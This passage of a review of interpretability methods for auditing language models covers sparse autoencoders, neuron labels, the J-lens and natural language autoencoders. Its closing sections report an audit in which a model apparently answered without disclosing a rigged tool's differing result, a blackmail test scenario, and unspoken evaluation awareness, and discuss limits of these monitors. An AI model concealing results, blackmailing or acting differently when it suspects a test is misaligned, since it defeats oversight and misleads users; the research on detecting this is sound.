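Suppose an SAE has learned the directions A, B and C from the example above, with constants of zero and a threshold of 0.2. For the activation (1, 0), the scores are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Only A's score exceeds the threshold, and the decoder rebuilds (1, 0) exactly. For (0.5, 0.87), the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the decoder uses A and B and returns (0.25, 0.43). These are the right two features, but the rebuilt activation is half as long as the original.

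Practical SAEs are far larger. Engels and colleagues studied SAEs that rewrite activations of fewer than 5,000 numbers using dictionaries of up to about a million entries, typically with around 60 active at a time.

After training, the dictionary entries are numbered but not named. To label one, researchers run the original network on a large body of text, collect the passages where the entry's score is highest, and ask a language model what they have in common. They then test the label by asking a model to use it to predict which new passages activate the entry. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) used 100 passages that activated the entry and 100 that did not. The label "adverbs that express frequency" scored 0.94 out of 1 for one entry. The average label scored 0.72, and guessing would score about 0.5. A good label is weak evidence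 that the network uses the feature, because SAEs trained on networks with random weights also yield plausible labels, according to work cited in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026).

### Linking features with attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how active features led to a particular output, which a list of those features does not. To build one, researchers first replace parts of the network with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but rebuild a part's output from its input. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) describes doing this for every attention unit and perceptron in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Each transcoder feature adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, and features in later layers read the stream along fixed directions, so one feature's contribution to another is roughly its activation multiplied by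 a fixed weight. Suppose a model names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2, and its weight to a feature that promotes the word "Austin" is 0.4, it contributes 0.8. Researchers calculate all such contributions for the prompt and drop the small ones, which may leave a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". They can check the path by suppressing "Texas" in the original model and seeing whether the answer changes.

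Extending this from one output to a wiring diagram of the whole network is harder. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, note that even with a perfect dictionary, large weights can connect unrelated features, because all the features have to pass through a residual stream with far fewer entries than there are features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, many weights connected features that were never active together in millions of tokens. An attribution graph leaves out such pairs because it covers only features that are active on one prompt, but for the same reason it doesn't show what the network would do on another prompt.

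### What sparse autoencoders miss

An attribution graph or a list of features can include only what the dictionary captures, and every SAE leaves out some of the activation. Engels and colleagues found that this reconstruction error is highly predictable from the activation itself. A linear map predicted about half of the error vector and over 90% of its size, although the results varied between SAEs (15% to 72% for the vector and 70% to 95% for the size). The dictionary is therefore missing some structured information, since random noise would not be predictable from the activation.

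A bigger dictionary would recover only part of the SAE's reconstruction error. Larger SAEs mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones. In the middle layers, the part of the error that a linear map could not predict stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude with the number of active entries held fixed. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on this remainder, the features were harder to interpret. The error also affects the model's predictions, because replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction raised the loss in proportion to the error's size.

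Some of the remainder may not consist of directions. Using an SAE assumes that a direction has the same meaning at every strength, and that the sum of two directions combines their meanings. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he added it. He also found pairs of vectors whose sum steered the model towards a third, unrelated task. He searched for these vectors, and the model may never produce them by itself, but he sees no reason to regard an SAE's directions as more natural. His results show that both assumptions can fail, but not how often they fail in ordinary use.

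Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting a leading SAE at one layer usually made a language model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that it is hard to convert an SAE's errors into training compute accurately. Even if the estimate is only roughly right, an auditor who studies the reconstruction is studying a much weaker model than the one she has to assess, and it could lack abilities that the stronger model has.

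The entries that an SAE does learn may not be the units that the network uses. Paulo and Belrose describe how a single feature in a small SAE can split into several more specific ones in a larger SAE. In a related problem called feature absorption, an SAE has one entry for words that start with L and another for "lion", and the general entry does not activate on "lion". The sparsity rule encourages this because a "lion" entry that also carries the information about the first letter lets the SAE activate one entry instead of two. The label "starts with L" then looks correct on every passage that activates the general entry, even though the entry misses some words that start with L. An auditor who monitors a "deception" entry could similarly miss a kind of deception that has its own entry.

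An SAE's dictionary also depends on its seed, the random starting point of its training. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They counted an entry as shared if the other SAE had a counterpart whose direction was within about 46 degrees of it. For SAEs with 131,000 entries trained on part of Llama 3 8B, 30% of the entries were shared. For a smaller language model, Pythia 160M, 42% were shared. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the entries in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched entries had good labels, so one training run can miss features that another finds. The shared fraction was higher for SAEs with an older type of sparsity penalty and lower for larger dictionaries.

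The disagreement may matter less than these percentages suggest. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that an average entry reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs. Removing the entries that almost never reappeared barely changed the reconstruction or the model's predictions, while removing a quarter as many stable entries did much more damage. The labels of the unstable entries mentioned fragments of words more often (38.9%, against 11.3% for stable entries). As a group, the unstable entries covered much the same region of activation space in every run. This could happen if the network represents a concept in a plane, as some models do for the days of the week, because many different pairs of directions describe the same plane equally well. But these results may not hold for Llama 3 8B, which is far larger than GPT-2 and is where Paulo and Belrose found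 the least overlap.

### Tests against simple probes

An imperfect dictionary could still be useful for practical tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. They trained ordinary probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. They trained other probes on an SAE's scores, using only the 16 or 128 entries whose scores differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

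With over a hundred datasets and many versions of each probe, some SAE probes would beat other methods by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore picked the method that did best on validation data for each dataset, and tested whether including SAE probes among the options improved the average test score. With plenty of training data, an SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Including them also produced no average gain when examples were few, unbalanced or mislabelled, although they had seemed more likely to help in these conditions because a dictionary of meaningful features should make it easier to find the right one.

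SAE probes also tended to do worse than ordinary ones when the test texts differed from the training texts. In one such case, a probe for the phrase "living room" relied partly on an entry for scientific equipment. Removing the less relevant entries improved that probe's score slightly, but doing the same on a different task made the probe worse.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. The team found that simple probes detected harmful requests in unfamiliar data better than SAE-based ones, and it made SAE research a lower priority. The two results are not fully independent, since Nanda worked on both.

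Both tests concern concepts that people can already name and label, which is where probes are strongest. They are weaker evidence about whether SAEs can find something that nobody has thought to look for. Auditing contests with hidden flaws test that more directly. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried using SAEs to find unanticipated problems in datasets, such as misleading cues and wrong labels. The SAEs found some, but simpler methods found them too.

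### The 2026 case for neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that superposition had been the wrong diagnosis. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* re-examines evidence that he had helped to collect. He now explains the cat-and-car neuron as responding to a V shape found in both cats and cars, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

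Cammarata also revisits a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in InceptionV1 in 2019, in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over a set of dog detectors. They concluded that the network was storing "car" in superposition for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this type.

Cammarata's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. He trained a version with the same size and data but more recent improvements to the architecture, and 99% to 100% of its last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition had made the original neurons hard to interpret, the smaller networks should have run short of neurons and combined unrelated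 concepts in the same ones. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. As training continues, a neuron also starts responding to triggers neighbouring its original one. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". An auditor who saw only the end result might think "iy" and "do it yourself" had nothing in common.

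For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's output, so a neuron that can be positive or negative has two. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable. He calls the new figures preliminary. They depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation the labeller considers. For example, a neuron that responds to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

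Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a component called a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, or experts, while the rest stay idle. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero for each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This matters for labelling because weak activations are the hardest to describe.

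They then had AI agents experiment on individual neurons and write short descriptions of them. Given only a description, a judge model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because someone told that a neuron responds to Colorado could pass it without knowing whether the neuron also responds to Utah. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values a model had predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage it could have repaired. The agents also used the descriptions to write new texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Writing such texts requires correctly predicting how a neuron will respond to inputs nobody has tried, which is what Sharkey and colleagues ask of an explanation.

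*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) examines how the pruning result changes with model size. It measures how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token so that their loss rises by no more than 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rises in the other three dense (non-mixture-of-experts) families tested, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, an auditor would have to combine more labels as models grew.

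The 92.2% figure also depends partly on what Tigges and colleagues counted. They did not touch a shared expert that processes every token. By inneratom-ai's calculation, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, instead of 7.8%, when that expert is included.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) interpreted neurons by what each one adds to the residual stream, rather than by which inputs activate it. A neuron in a perceptron multiplies its activation by one fixed vector and adds the result, so its contribution always lies along the same line, however varied the inputs. They interpreted these vectors with the Jacobian lens, which lists the words an activation makes a model more likely to output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of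 a Gospel. It contributes "John" in both cases, because the tool is called John the Ripper.

In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. The results suggest that some neurons look polysemantic because researchers had labelled them by their triggers rather than their effects. A neuron still does not reliably detect one particular use of a concept, so an auditor who sees the "John" neuron fire has to look at the context to know which John is involved.

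Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons chosen by an AI agent or a simple similarity search usually detect harmful text less well than probes trained on labelled examples. However, the neurons detect it better than a keyword search and need no training or labels of their own.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. The stream has to carry information from every layer at once, so compression is more useful there. Superposition everywhere would also create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. If she is right, an auditor who could read the neurons would still have to separate the overlapping directions in the residual stream, either with an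 SAE or by tracing which neurons wrote to it.

Not everyone has returned to neurons. In August, Turner and colleagues still treated them as polysemantic and a poor starting point for reading a model's weights. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Cammarata's account allows for this, because he attributes hard-to-read neurons to older architectures. His account also implies that an auditor has to check whether the neurons in her network are readable.

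### Objections to the neuron programme

Critics responded to Cammarata's essay within weeks. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and thought it made none of the underlying problems easier. Calling it a hunch was fair in October, when the figures for language models came from preliminary audits. That criticism is weaker after the November papers, in which Tigges and colleagues tested their descriptions on new text and inneratom-ai repeated the pruning measurement on other models. Potts's second criticism holds up better, because the papers offer better labels for single neurons, but an auditor's hardest questions are usually about behaviour that many neurons produce together.

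Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. His number and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Cammarata counts neuron poles that have one main job, while Hilton is describing how well researchers understand the whole model. Someone could know the main job of every neuron without knowing how 286,000 of them combine to produce a word. The experiments so far mostly test what Cammarata measures. Tigges and colleagues, for example, replaced a neuron's activations with predicted ones but left the rest of the model in place. A test closer to Hilton's concern would replace most of a model's neurons with predictions from their descriptions and measure how much of its ability remained.

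Nanda found the essay interesting but did not think it changed the overall outlook for interpretability much. Cammarata has acknowledged that some readers took his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. As inneratom-ai notes, the research lab Transluce showed in November 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both small and faithful to the model. This makes neurons comparable to SAE features for explaining what caused a single output, but it does not show that either describes the whole model.

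Another objection is that legibility depends on the text researchers use to measure it. In testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the argument starts from the purpose of the field, which is to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description that works on familiar text may say little more than the prompt itself does. The post asks for tests on several harder kinds of text:

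- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
- gibberish and tokens known to cause strange behaviour
- the instructions that developers write for their models
- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards

The objection leaves open whether neuron descriptions are accurate on such text. The 95% figure cannot settle this, because a comparison with random text mostly tests whether a description fits a neuron's usual triggers. The texts that the agents wrote to activate neurons are a somewhat stronger test because they were new, but the agents wrote them to fit the descriptions, so they could not reveal a trigger that the descriptions had left out. A neuron that responds to Colorado in ordinary text might also respond to a string of characters in a jailbreak, and an auditor would need to test it on jailbreaks to find out.

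## Translating activations into words

Neurons and SAE entries need labels before an auditor can read them. Other methods turn a whole activation directly into words. The simplest produce a ranked list of tokens. The most elaborate use a second language model to write a description in ordinary sentences, which is easier to read but can include false statements.

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

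The logit lens applies a model's unembedding matrix, which the model itself uses only after the last layer, to activations from earlier layers. An auditor takes the activation at, say, layer 20 of 60, multiplies it by this matrix, and reads off the tokens with the highest scores.

Applying the unembedding to a layer's activations usually gives sensible results in the last few layers, because the few remaining updates do not change the residual stream much. In early layers the results are often meaningless, because the model may store the same concept along a different direction there. For example, it may store "spider" along one direction at layer 20 and translate it into another by layer 60, and the unembedding matches only the second.

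Suppose the residual stream has two entries, and the unembedding's row is (1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "river". If an early layer represents a spider as (0, 2), the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0 and "river" a score of 2.

To read the early layer correctly, an auditor needs to know what the later layers do to its activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a method for estimating this, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. A Jacobian is a matrix of sensitivities. Here it records how much each entry of the final activation changes when one entry of the earlier activation changes very slightly. Anthropic's researchers computed Jacobians on 1,000 prompts and averaged them:

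J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's activation at the same position or a later one. The result is one fixed matrix per layer. To read an activation h, the auditor multiplies it by this matrix and then treats the product as if it had come from the last layer:

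lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

W_U is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies just before it. In the example with two entries, suppose a small increase in the second entry raises the first entry of the final activation by 1.4 times as much on one prompt and 0.4 times as much on another, for an average of 0.9. If the whole averaged matrix has rows (0.2, 0.9) and (0.7, 0.1), it turns (0, 2) into (1.8, 0.2). If we leave out the rescaling, "spider" now scores 1.8 and "river" 0.2. The logit lens is the special case in which the matrix leaves every vector unchanged.

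The averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say "spider" with what it is doing with spiders in that prompt. Including later positions matters too, because a model can retrieve a word that it is unlikely to say next. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, gives the example of a model that retrieves "basketball" as soon as it reads "Michael Jordan". In Anthropic's tests, a J-lens that considered just the next token was only slightly better than the logit lens.

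An older alternative, the tuned lens, learns a matrix for each layer that predicts the model's output. It tends to skip the intermediate steps and show the answer. According to the review, this is because a matrix fitted to predictions learns what usually follows from "basketball", including what later layers compute from it. A Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to set off that further processing, so the result stays closer to what the activation contains now.

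### J-space and multi-step reasoning

Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" ranked high in the J-lens at the middle layers, though it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model was using "spider", the researchers swapped it with "ant". The J-lens assigns each token a direction at each layer, so they measured how much of each word's direction the activations contained and exchanged the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activations unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

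They repeated this on 50 factual prompts with one unstated step, replacing that step with a random alternative of the same kind. The answer that matched the alternative became the model's top choice on 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The J-lens can also follow longer calculations. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42 a few layers later, and finally 49.

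Exchanging "spider" for "ant" took effect about 17% earlier than exchanging "8" for "6", which suggests that the model represents the animal before it has computed the number. If the animal exchange worked only because "spider" and "8" have similar directions, so that it also exchanged some "8" for "6", both exchanges should work at the same layers. The outside review finds this argument persuasive, although in its own reproduction on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, the two kinds of exchange worked about equally well on some prompts.

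*Verbalizable Representations* uses the term J-space for the part of an activation that J-lens directions can describe. J-space includes only sums of a few J-lens directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative coefficients. An activation's J-space component is the closest such sum. The number of directions is limited because a vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has entries, so a sum of enough token directions could reproduce almost any activation.

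The J-space component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations, yet much of the model's reasoning depended on it. For 90 prompts with an unstated step, the researchers made a vector for that step without using the J-lens, by averaging activations from other prompts that implied the same thing. They then split each vector into its J-space component and the rest. Swapping only the J-space components changed the answer as expected on 61% of trials. Swapping the rest, which carried most of the variance, did so on 28%. This fell to 6% when the researchers held the J-space component fixed so that later layers could not restore the concept there. As in Lampinen and colleagues' small network, a component that accounted for little of the variance was still important.

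Other abilities hardly depend on J-space. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, asked it to do several things, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in J-space while it read each question.

| Task | Response before the exchange | Response after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
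| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Decide whether a passage with a French sentence inserted switches language | Yes | Yes |

The model evidently encodes the language in more than one place, and uses the J-space copy to answer questions about it but not to write in it. Counting works similarly. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with fixed-width lines, it broke its lines at about the right column, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not affect where the model broke its lines.

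To test J-space as a whole, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token over a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to output. The model could still answer multiple-choice questions, classify the sentiment of a text and judge whether a sentence was grammatical. Its scores on translation, summarising and multi-step questions fell well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Removing J-space hurt performance on mathematical word problems much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. This fits the view that models use written reasoning to store intermediate results, and it suggests that the J-lens is most useful to auditors when the model has written nothing down.

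Anthropic's researchers use the term "automatic" for the abilities that survive, but they cannot predict which ones those will be. An auditor has to run the experiment on an unfamiliar task before inferring anything from a concept's absence.

### What the J-lens leaves out

The J-lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, appears as two entries, "prompt" and "injection", so the auditor has to notice that they belong together. A concept with no short name may be spread over many tokens or not appear at all.

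The list also does not show how the concepts relate. A reader can easily guess the connection between "spider", "legs" and "eight", but an auditor who saw "user", "assistant" and "deceive" could not tell who was deceiving whom. At some positions, the top tokens make no sense, and the researchers cannot tell whether these tokens are noise or real content they do not recognise.

The experiments with Spanish and line widths point to a more serious problem for auditing. A model that can break lines correctly without involving J-space might also carry out a harmful behaviour without involving it, once training has made that behaviour routine. *Verbalizable Representations* therefore does not claim that the J-lens is sufficient for monitoring.

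According to the outside review, false positives are likely as well as omissions, because an average over ordinary text can give only a rough direction for each concept. One reader of the review tested whether a J-lens for a small Qwen model could detect when the model silently followed a hint. It scored 0.746 on new data, compared with 0.690 for a method that only weighed the words in the transcript. The gap was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance as convincing.

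In roughly the first third of a model's layers, the J-lens shows little that makes sense. Either these layers could hold nothing the model could put into words, or the J-lens could be unable to read them. *R-lens* provides evidence that the J-lens's limits are at least part of the reason. The J-lens uses a Jacobian, which is computed backwards from the last layer, and errors build up along the way. The R-lens reduces these errors by treating certain non-linear steps as constants. On a question that referred to Japan only as the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, whereas the J-lens did not show it until layer 14. On nearly all the models tested, removing the R-lens directions for such unstated steps also reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens ones, so the early readings reflect something that the models use.

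Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) combined this correction with two others in the J++ lens, which they released in October. They found that some positions in a text contribute very noisy Jacobians, which spoil the average. The J++ lens sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and learns how much weight to give each one, which mostly means discarding the bad clusters. A final filter removes meaningless tokens. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it takes no more compute to use than the original, and it still produces a list of single tokens. In their tests, it showed unstated reasoning steps more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens.

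These methods may not suit small models. *J-Lens*, an attempted replication, found that the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The R-lens had no advantage over the J-lens in the smallest models. Anthropic's main experiments used large commercial models, and its researchers do not know how J-space changes with model size.

### Activation oracles

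Sentences can express relations that a list of tokens cannot, so researchers have trained language models to answer questions about activations. Karvonen and colleagues named these models activation oracles. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the training works. In one example, a user asks an assistant for a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The oracle receives an activation from the conversation and a question about how the assistant engages the user, and it learns to answer that the assistant presents paradoxes involving quantum mechanics. The researchers can check the answer because they know what the user asked for.

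This need for known answers is the method's main weakness. The most important questions in an audit are usually ones whose answers nobody knows, so the auditor has to hope that the oracle's training carries over to them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could raise or lower the oracles' scores by about 10%. The oracles also gave confident, made-up answers. For example, when given an activation from a conversation about bypassing electronic locks, one produced an unrelated explanation about how memorable a brand name was.

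A question can also reveal the expected answer. If an auditor asks whether a model represents its user as Russian, an oracle can answer yes because the question makes that plausible, without using the activation.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs neither questions nor known answers. It consists of two models, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the activation verbalizer and the activation reconstructor. They are easier to remember as a describer and a rebuilder. To process one activation:

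1. Researchers record an activation h from the model under study, usually about two thirds of the way through its layers, and scale it to length one.
2. The describer, which began as a copy of that model, receives a fixed prompt in which h takes the place of one token's vector. It writes four or five short passages about h.
3. The rebuilder, which began as a copy of the model's layers up to the one that produced h, reads only this description and outputs an activation ĥ.
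4. The researchers calculate the reconstruction loss, ‖h − ĥ‖², which is the squared distance between the two activations.

The rebuilder does not receive h, so it can do well only if the description carries information about h. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* notes that Slava Chalnev independently arrived at much the same design.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report progress as the fraction of variance explained:

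FVE = 1 − (average loss) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A rebuilder that output the mean activation for every description would have a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. If activations had an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean, an average loss of 0.15 would give an FVE of 0.7 (1 − 0.15/0.5).

Untrained copies of the model cannot do either job, because the model has never received one of its own middle-layer activations as if it were a word. To give them a warm start, the researchers cut passages off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The describer learns to produce these descriptions from the activations at the cut-off points, and the rebuilder learns the reverse. This brings the FVE to about 0.3 to 0.4. It also means the describer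 starts out imitating Opus 4.5's guesses about what goes on inside a language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces biases they have not studied carefully.

Reinforcement learning then improves the descriptions. The describer writes several candidates for each activation, and a candidate earns a higher reward when it gives the rebuilder a smaller loss. If three candidates lead to losses of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, training makes the third more likely in future and the first less likely. Meanwhile, the rebuilder learns to make better use of the descriptions. By the end of training, the FVE is 0.6 to 0.8.

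The reconstruction loss doesn't reward readable text, so the two models could develop a private code. In early experiments without the warm start, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The warm start and a penalty for drifting too far from ordinary language seem to prevent this. To check for subtler codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French or shuffled their passages. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

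A high FVE does not guarantee a complete description. An NLA with an FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and the J-space component, which is very important for multi-step reasoning, accounts for less than 10% of the variance. A description could in principle omit that component and still contain enough information to reconstruct most of the activation.

NLAs also require a lot of compute. Training one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half of reinforcement learning on 16 high-end processors. The describer writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing every position in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. A J-lens reading needs only a matrix multiplication and the usual unembedding.

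### Russian replies to English prompts

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic audited it with NLAs. Early versions of the model sometimes replied in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language to prompts entirely in English. One prompt that got a Russian reply mentioned vodka, which seemed a likely cause. But NLA descriptions of activations from before that word already mentioned Russian, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

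Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such transcripts, each with a different language. In all five, the descriptions named the language of the eventual reply long before the model began to write in it, and they almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's "real" first language was not English.

Because this idea appeared so early and on so little evidence, the researchers suspected the training data. Someone might have translated prompts into English but mistakenly left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to infer a user's first language from faint signs and reply in it. The researchers searched the data and found examples that matched this explanation.

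An auditor with an activation oracle would have had to think to ask about the user's nationality. The researchers got the idea from the NLA's output without asking a question, and could then check it against independent evidence. Finding the faulty training examples makes their explanation much more likely, although retraining the model without those examples would be a stricter test.

### The tool that answered 492

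In another case from the same audit, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code-execution tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model told the user the answer was 491 without mentioning the tool's different result. Its instructions described tool outputs as hidden from the user but also required it to report results accurately.

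The user received the right answer, but an auditor would want to know whether the model had misread the tool's output, ignored it or deliberately concealed it. The NLA descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 had worked out the answer, 491, before it called the tool, and later used that answer instead of the tool's. They also referred to deception and to awareness that something was wrong, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer that the model noticed the discrepancy as it wrote and had not planned to deceive.

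The researchers checked the account with an attribution graph. A feature for "ends with 91" was active while the model was still reading the problem, and it influenced the final answer more strongly than a feature for "ends in 92", which matched the tool's result. This supports the claim that the model had calculated the answer in advance. The graph is weaker evidence about intent, because it traces where the number came from, not why the model didn't mention the tool's result.

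*Verbalizable Representations* describes an Opus 4.6 audit scenario of the same kind, in which "hiding" appeared in the J-lens as the model called the tool, before any wrong result had come back. The researchers attribute this to the instructions, which presented tool calls as private. "Secret" appeared just after the wrong result. Neither word shows whether the model meant to keep something from the user or was only representing its instructions about tool outputs. To tell which, an auditor would need to know how the concepts were related, and the J-lens doesn't show that.

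### Measuring unspoken awareness of a test

Anthropic also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness that a model does not express. One safety test checks whether Opus 4.6 will resort to blackmail. The model plays an assistant that learns that an engineer is about to replace it and that the engineer is having an affair. In one transcript, the model did not blackmail the engineer, and it never mentioned in its written reasoning that the scenario might be a test. But an NLA description of one activation included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

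To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 tokens at random from the model's responses in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A second model labeled whether each description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as showing test awareness if at least one of its 50 descriptions referred to a test. Two of the researchers labeled 186 descriptions by hand, and their labels matched the second model's on 97% of them.

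The researchers first applied this measure to 50 transcripts of Anthropic's staff using the model for coding. Two (4%) counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. They treated this rate as an approximate noise floor. Of 16 evaluations, 10 had rates above 5%, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. Spoken suspicion exceeded 5% only in the blackmail test. An auditor who relied on what the model said would have missed most of what the NLA detected.

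Nobody can observe directly how strongly a model suspects a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved in the right direction when they changed something that should affect suspicion. Besides comparing tests with ordinary use, they tried two other changes:

- They steered the model towards or away from its representation of being in a test. On all six evaluations they tried, the measured awareness rose or fell as expected.
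- They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. One chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a laboratory. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

The steering result is less informative than the prompt-rewriting result because it shows only that an NLA can detect a representation of testing that researchers added. Rewriting the prompts changes what the model reads without directly editing its activations, which is closer to an audit.

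These checks support using the measure to compare different evaluations, or versions of the same one, but they do not make it calibrated. A rate of 20% does not mean that the model suspects a test 20% of the time, or that it is 20% sure. The rate also depends heavily on the choice to use 50 tokens. If each token in an ordinary transcript independently had the same small chance of a flag, a rate of 4% with 50 tokens would become about 34% with 500, with no change in the model.

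The measure can also be too low. In the blackmail test, the model voiced suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, and a random sample of 50 could easily miss the short stretch where the model mentioned the test. Even the descriptions of tokens near that stretch showed no sign of suspicion.

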